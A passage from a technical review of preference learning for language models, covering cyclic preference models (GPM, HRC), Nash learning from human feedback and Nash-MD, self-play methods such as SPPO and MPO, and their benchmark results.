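If y is 1 for every response, the formula becomes x_A − x_B, which is the Bradley-Terry model. All the arrows then end on one horizontal line above the origin, so they can't go all the way round the origin. Inclusion Arena used the same formula to look for cycles on leaderboards.

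For more complicated preferences, the GPM gives each response several pairs of numbers and adds up each pair's contribution to the log-odds. Zhang and colleagues prove that k pairs are enough to reproduce any table of log-odds for k responses. One way to do this is to assign one pair to each response. In the pair assigned to response i, i has x = 1, every other response has x = 0, and each response j has y equal to half the log-odds of i over j. When i is compared with j, the pairs assigned to i and j each contribute half the log-odds of i over j, and all other pairs contribute zero.

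In experiments, however, the GPM represented each response with only two to eight numbers, while a language model can write an unlimited number of responses. The GPM therefore cannot represent every set of preferences either, though it can represent more than a single score can.

Zhang and colleagues tested the GPM on artificial preference cycles that they built from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. On four such datasets, the GPM predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model reached between 50.0% and 62.9%. Scores can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the highest accuracy a Bradley-Terry model can reach is 66.7% if the three are equally common. It came close to that on three of the datasets, although Zhang and colleagues compare its results to random guessing. The experiment confirms that the GPM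 can learn a clean cycle, but does not show whether it can find one in noisy human labels.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the GPM raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each test item pairs a good response with a bad one, and a single score is enough to rank them. The gains must therefore come from easier training or better generalisation, not from the GPM's ability to represent cyclic preferences.

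### Separating the ordered part from the cyclic part

With only two numbers per response, the GPM can't represent a cycle of three responses together with a fourth that beats them all. Each response's two numbers define an arrow from the origin, and a response beats only those whose arrows lie within half a turn of its own in one direction. The arrows in a cycle surround the origin, so they can't all lie within that half-turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove more generally that however many numbers the GPM uses per response, some cycle is complicated enough that the model can't also represent a response that beats all its members.

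Their remedy, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), adds an ordinary score to the GPM:

log-odds(A over B) = r_A − r_B + cyclic term(A, B)

Here the cyclic term is the GPM's skew-symmetric product. The vectors have a fixed length, so this term is bounded, and a response with a high enough score beats every member of any cycle.

The model rests on a theorem that any table of log-odds splits in exactly one way into score differences and a remainder that averages to zero for each response. In the earlier example, where A beats B and C with probability 0.6 each and B beats C with probability 0.95, the scores are the same as in the squared-error fit and rank B first. The remainder adds 0.98 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. This cyclic part is large even though the preferences contain no majority cycle, and it accounts for all of A's majority over B, since the scores alone favor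 B.

Huang and colleagues tested HRC on artificial data in which one response beats three others that form a cycle. The accuracy of HRC and of a GPM with four numbers rose first from 50% to about 75%, as they learned which response was best, and then towards 100%, as they learned the cycle. HRC completed the first stage faster and reached a higher final accuracy. A GPM with two numbers failed to learn the cycle.

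On RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses, the differences were small:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best GPM | Best HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Removing parts of HRC changed the results by similar amounts, and sometimes improved them. One Llama version reached 71.3% without the fixed vector length that the theory relies on. The split between the two parts was also imperfect. The cyclic term contains no ranking information only if the vectors average to zero, but in one trained model their average was (0.13, −0.51). A developer therefore can't assume that HRC's score contains everything people agree on.

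### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues also change the training goal. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, two policies each write a response to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. The win rate of a policy π against an opponent π′ is

P(π over π′) = the average of p(y over y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

The goal is a *Nash policy*, one that no opponent beats more than half the time.

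Even in a preference cycle, where every single response loses to another one, some policy wins at least half its comparisons against every opponent. This is possible because a policy can write different responses at random. Let v be the highest win rate that a player can guarantee when it has to commit to its policy first. Both players have the same options and their win rates add up to 1, so if both play as well as possible, the player who commits second gets 1 − v. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order of commitment makes no difference in a game like this, a result called the minimax theorem. Hence v = 1 − v, so v is one half.

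For the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 2/3, let a, b and c be the probabilities with which a policy writes each response. Against this policy, the single responses win with probability

- A: 1/2 + (b − c)/6
- B: 1/2 + (c − a)/6
- C: 1/2 + (a − b)/6

None of these can exceed one half, so b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b. The three probabilities must therefore be equal, and the Nash policy writes each response a third of the time. The three responses would also get equal scores, but RLHF with those scores would leave the reference policy unchanged. If the reference policy wrote A 90% of the time, the trained policy would too, and a policy that always wrote C would beat it 64% of the time.

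If the cycle is uneven, the Nash policy can favour a response with a modest average win rate. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, while B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6. A has the highest average win rate, so the fitted scores rank it first. The Nash policy produces A and B one sixth of the time each and C two thirds of the time, because C beats A.

When A beats both B and C with probability 0.6, the only Nash policy always writes A, however strongly people prefer B to C. It beats every other policy because A wins 60% of comparisons whenever the opponent writes B or C. The fitted scores, by contrast, put B first when labellers compare all pairs equally often.

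### Staying close to the reference policy

In practice, Munos and colleagues subtract β × KL(π, π_ref) from the policy's payoff and penalise the opponent in the same way. They prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. Each policy is then the best reply to itself, so it is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp( w(y)/β )

where w(y) is the win rate of response y against the policy itself. IPO has the same formula, but measures win rates against a fixed distribution of responses.

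This difference changes which response is most likely in the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.95. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the regularised Nash policy produces A 63.6% of the time, B 30.5% and C 5.9%. IPO, with opponents drawn uniformly, favours B, because B's frequent wins over C give it a high average win rate. The Nash policy rarely produces C, so those wins add little to B's win rate against that policy.

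Computing the equilibrium is harder than maximising a score, because the opponent changes whenever the policy does. In the 2/3 cycle, the best reply to a policy that always writes A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. Many methods cycle around the equilibrium in this way, and only the average of their past policies converges. Each past policy is a large language model, so storing or sampling from all of them would be impractical.

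*Nash-MD*, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, has a final policy that converges. Each update has two steps, where η is the step size:

1. Form an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference policy. The mixture is proportional to π(y)^(1 − ηβ) × π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Make the new policy proportional to the mixture's probability of y times exp(η × the win rate of y against the mixture).

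The first step pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, which stops it from circling. With suitably shrinking steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T updates is at most

8 / ( β² × (T + 1) )

For β = 0.1 this is 800/(T + 1), so it takes about 8,000 exact updates to guarantee a divergence of 0.1.

Applying the method to language models requires further approximations. The current policy generates one response, the mixture generates another, and a pairwise preference model compares them. A gradient step then makes the first response more likely if its win probability, minus the penalty, exceeds one half. Computing the mixture over all possible texts is infeasible, so Munos and colleagues instead mix the two policies' predictions for each next token. They leave the effect of this change for future work.

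Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The judge preferred the best Nash-MD policy, trained against an opponent that gave the reference policy a weight of one eighth, to an RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. When the opponent was the reference policy alone, the judge preferred the trained policy to the RLHF policy in only 14.8% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison with RLHF is not a fair test, because the two methods relied on different models of preference and they had not tuned the settings thoroughly.

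### When winning and scoring disagree under Bradley-Terry

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy can produce any response, the policy with the highest average score also has the highest win rate against every opponent. Munos and colleagues show that when the policy is restricted, maximizing average score and maximizing win rate can lead to different policies.

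In their example, A has a score of log 9 (2.20), B has log 2 (0.69) and C has 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B with probability 9/11 and B beats C with probability 2/3. Suppose the policy has to write C exactly twice as often as A. It can always write B, or write A a third of the time and C two thirds, or combine these two options.

The mixture of A and C has an average score of 0.73, higher than B's 0.69, so RLHF without a penalty would choose it. But when the mixture meets a policy that always writes B, B wins with probability

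(2/3) × (2/3) + (1/3) × (2/11) = 50/99

or 50.5%. B also beats or ties with every combination of the two options, so preference optimisation would choose B. A's lead raises the mixture's average score by a lot, but a win counts only once, however far ahead the winner is.

A strong KL penalty can create this kind of restriction. If it heavily discourages changing the ratio between A and C, training can only change how often the policy writes B. The disagreement also depends on measuring success by win probability. Zhang and colleagues propose General Preference Optimisation (GPO), a training method that uses the average log-odds instead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds between two policies equal the difference in their average scores, so GPO would choose the mixture, as RLHF does.

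### When a Nash policy keeps several responses in use

Liu and colleagues study when a Nash policy without a KL penalty produces more than one response. If no two responses are exactly tied, the policy produces a single response when one response beats each of the others by a majority, and at least three when none does. It can't produce exactly two, because the one that beats the other would win more than half its comparisons against the policy, and no response can do that against a Nash policy.

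A preference cycle alone does not make the Nash policy vary its responses. In one example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the Nash policy always writes the fourth. They show that there is always a smallest group of responses that all beat everything outside the group, and that the Nash policy writes only responses from that group. If the group has three members, the policy uses all of them, but a larger group can include responses that the policy never writes. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, while D beats A but loses to B and C, also with probability 2/3. The Nash policy is then an equal mix of A, B and C, and it never writes D, which wins only 4/9 of its comparisons against that mix.

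Liu and colleagues also estimate the probability that one response beats all others when a panel of people ranks n responses according to the Luce model with bounded weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, this probability shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) for a panel of three, n^(−2/3) for a panel of five and 1/n for any panel with an even number of members. With three people, 100 times as many responses make a winner about ten times less likely. They conclude that Nash policies will usually preserve varied opinions, while RLHF tends to collapse to a single response.

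This result, like their result on cycles, concerns a small, fixed panel. When the population is very large and the weights are unequal, the Nash policy always outputs the response with the largest weight, as RLHF would without a penalty.

A Nash policy does not necessarily protect minority preferences. Without a KL penalty, if 51% of people prefer A to every alternative, the policy always produces A, and the other 49% never get the response they prefer. The policy varies its responses only when majority preferences form a cycle, such as when most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. With a KL penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning give a nonzero probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, and the strength of the penalty affects how varied the responses are.

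### Results on language models

Most recent methods of this kind train in rounds. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), for instance, samples several responses to each prompt from the current policy and estimates each one's win rate against the others. It then raises or lowers each response's log-probability in proportion to how far its win rate is above or below one half. This update can be used to seek a Nash policy under any preference model, including Bradley-Terry.

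In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) extend the game to conversations with several turns. Their method, multi-step preference optimisation (MPO), compares answers at every turn, while SPPO and DPO compare whole conversations. OMPO, a variant of MPO, converges faster in theory. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model using comparisons from PairRM, a small pairwise preference model, and GPT-4o mini graded the resulting conversations out of ten. Before this training, the model scored 6.223.

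| Method | Compares | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | whole conversations | 6.361 | 6.327 | 5.391 |
| Step-DPO | each turn | 6.433 | 6.553 | 6.442 |
| SPPO | whole conversations | 6.475 | 6.541 | 6.577 |
| MPO | each turn | 6.630 | 6.735 | 6.733 |
| OMPO | each turn | same as MPO | 6.736 | 6.776 |

OMPO scores 1.4 points higher than DPO after three rounds, mostly because DPO collapses in the third. If each method stops at its best round, the gap is 0.42. Comparing individual turns instead of whole conversations accounts for nearly half of that gap, since Step-DPO beats DPO by 0.19 and MPO beats SPPO by 0.16. Replacing DPO's loss adds about as much, 0.22 for whole conversations and 0.18 for single turns. This second gain may not come from dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption, because SPPO also trains on estimated win rates, while DPO uses only which conversation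 was best and which was worst.

Wu and colleagues found smaller differences in mathematics. Their starting model solved 70.5% of problems on average across two benchmarks. Using the same preference model, Step-DPO raised this to 71.8%, MPO to 72.6% and OMPO to 72.8%. Answers to such problems are right or wrong, so there is little reason to expect cycles in the preferences, and the advantage of MPO and OMPO probably comes from the training procedure.

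Zhang and colleagues compared the GPM with a Bradley-Terry model by using each to train Llama-3-8B with SPPO and with GPO. In all twelve comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, the policies trained with the GPM had higher raw win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. But they also wrote longer answers, and after correction for length the Bradley-Terry policies did better in ten of the twelve. In the third round of GPO with the larger preference models, for example, the raw win rate was 41.5% for the GPM policy and 38.6% for the Bradley-Terry policy. The GPM policy's answers were 65% longer, and after correction its win rate was 39.0%, compared with 40.4% for the Bradley-Terry policy.

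Huang and colleagues report better results for HRC. With preference models based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, their full method won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 40.9% for SPPO with a Bradley-Terry model and 42.1% for SPPO with the GPM. With a larger, 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 52.2%, compared with 48.8% for the Bradley-Terry version.

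These gains are also weak evidence that modelling cycles helps, because the full method gives HRC's cyclic part less weight than its ordered part. In the first round, the ordered part has a weight of 2 and the cyclic part 0. By the third, the weights are 1.58 and 0.42. On AlpacaEval, this schedule improved the corrected win rate by 1.75 percentage points over giving both parts a weight of 1.

### Cost and difficulty of training

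Nash learning needs fresh responses throughout training, whereas DPO can work from a fixed dataset. Nash-MD also has to run both the current and the reference policy to choose each token of the opponent's response.

The convergence theory is also far from practice. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed is proportional to 1/ε² for MPO and 1/ε for OMPO, where ε is the most that an opponent could gain by deviating. In small simulated worlds where they could calculate every quantity exactly, OMPO got very close to equilibrium after 100 updates and MPO after 2,000. The proofs apply to an average over all the policies from training, but in the language-model experiments they ran three rounds and used the last policy.

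Zhang and Ranganath argue that optimisation difficulties matter more than the choice of objective. They prove that improving a win-rate objective always improves the corresponding win rate, whereas improving the DPO objective does not always do so. In their experiments, however, methods that optimise win rates performed worse than the theory suggests, because training often failed to find good solutions. How well training optimised its objective predicted the results better than the choice of objective did. Zhang and Ranganath recommend running win-rate methods several times with different random seeds, and using win rates to decide when to stop DPO training.

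### Whose preferences count, and whether to honour a cycle

A Nash policy depends on whose preferences the developer averages, just as fitted scores do. In the example where A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, the Nash policy always writes A. If only 49% of the developer's labellers valued A, a majority would prefer B to both A and C, and the policy would always write B. A would still have a higher average value than B, 4.9 against 2.9, but win rates don't measure how much people care.

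Munos and colleagues argue that Nash policies are less sensitive than RLHF to small changes in the population. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that together form a cycle. When one group shrinks slightly, the Nash policy's probabilities change slightly, whereas RLHF without a penalty switches from always writing one response to always writing another. This stability comes from the cycle. With only two responses, a Nash policy without a penalty switches just as abruptly when the majority comes to prefer the other response.

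Whether a policy should mix responses when preferences form a cycle depends on where the cycle comes from. If three equal groups have conflicting tastes, writing each group's favourite a third of the time is a reasonable compromise, because for any single response there is another that two thirds of people would prefer. If the cycle comes from a judge's unreliable knowledge, as some of the violations that Chawla and colleagues found in comparisons of city populations seem to, mixing is a mistake. If three answers form an even cycle and only one is correct, a Nash policy would be wrong two thirds of the time.

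Treating every cyclic component as an error is also risky. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.95, discarding the cyclic part of the log-odds would give B the highest score, although 60% of people prefer A to B. A developer can't tell from the preference probabilities alone which kind of cycle they contain. Repeated labels from the same people would help separate stable disagreement from noise, and questions with known answers would show whether the judge is reliable.
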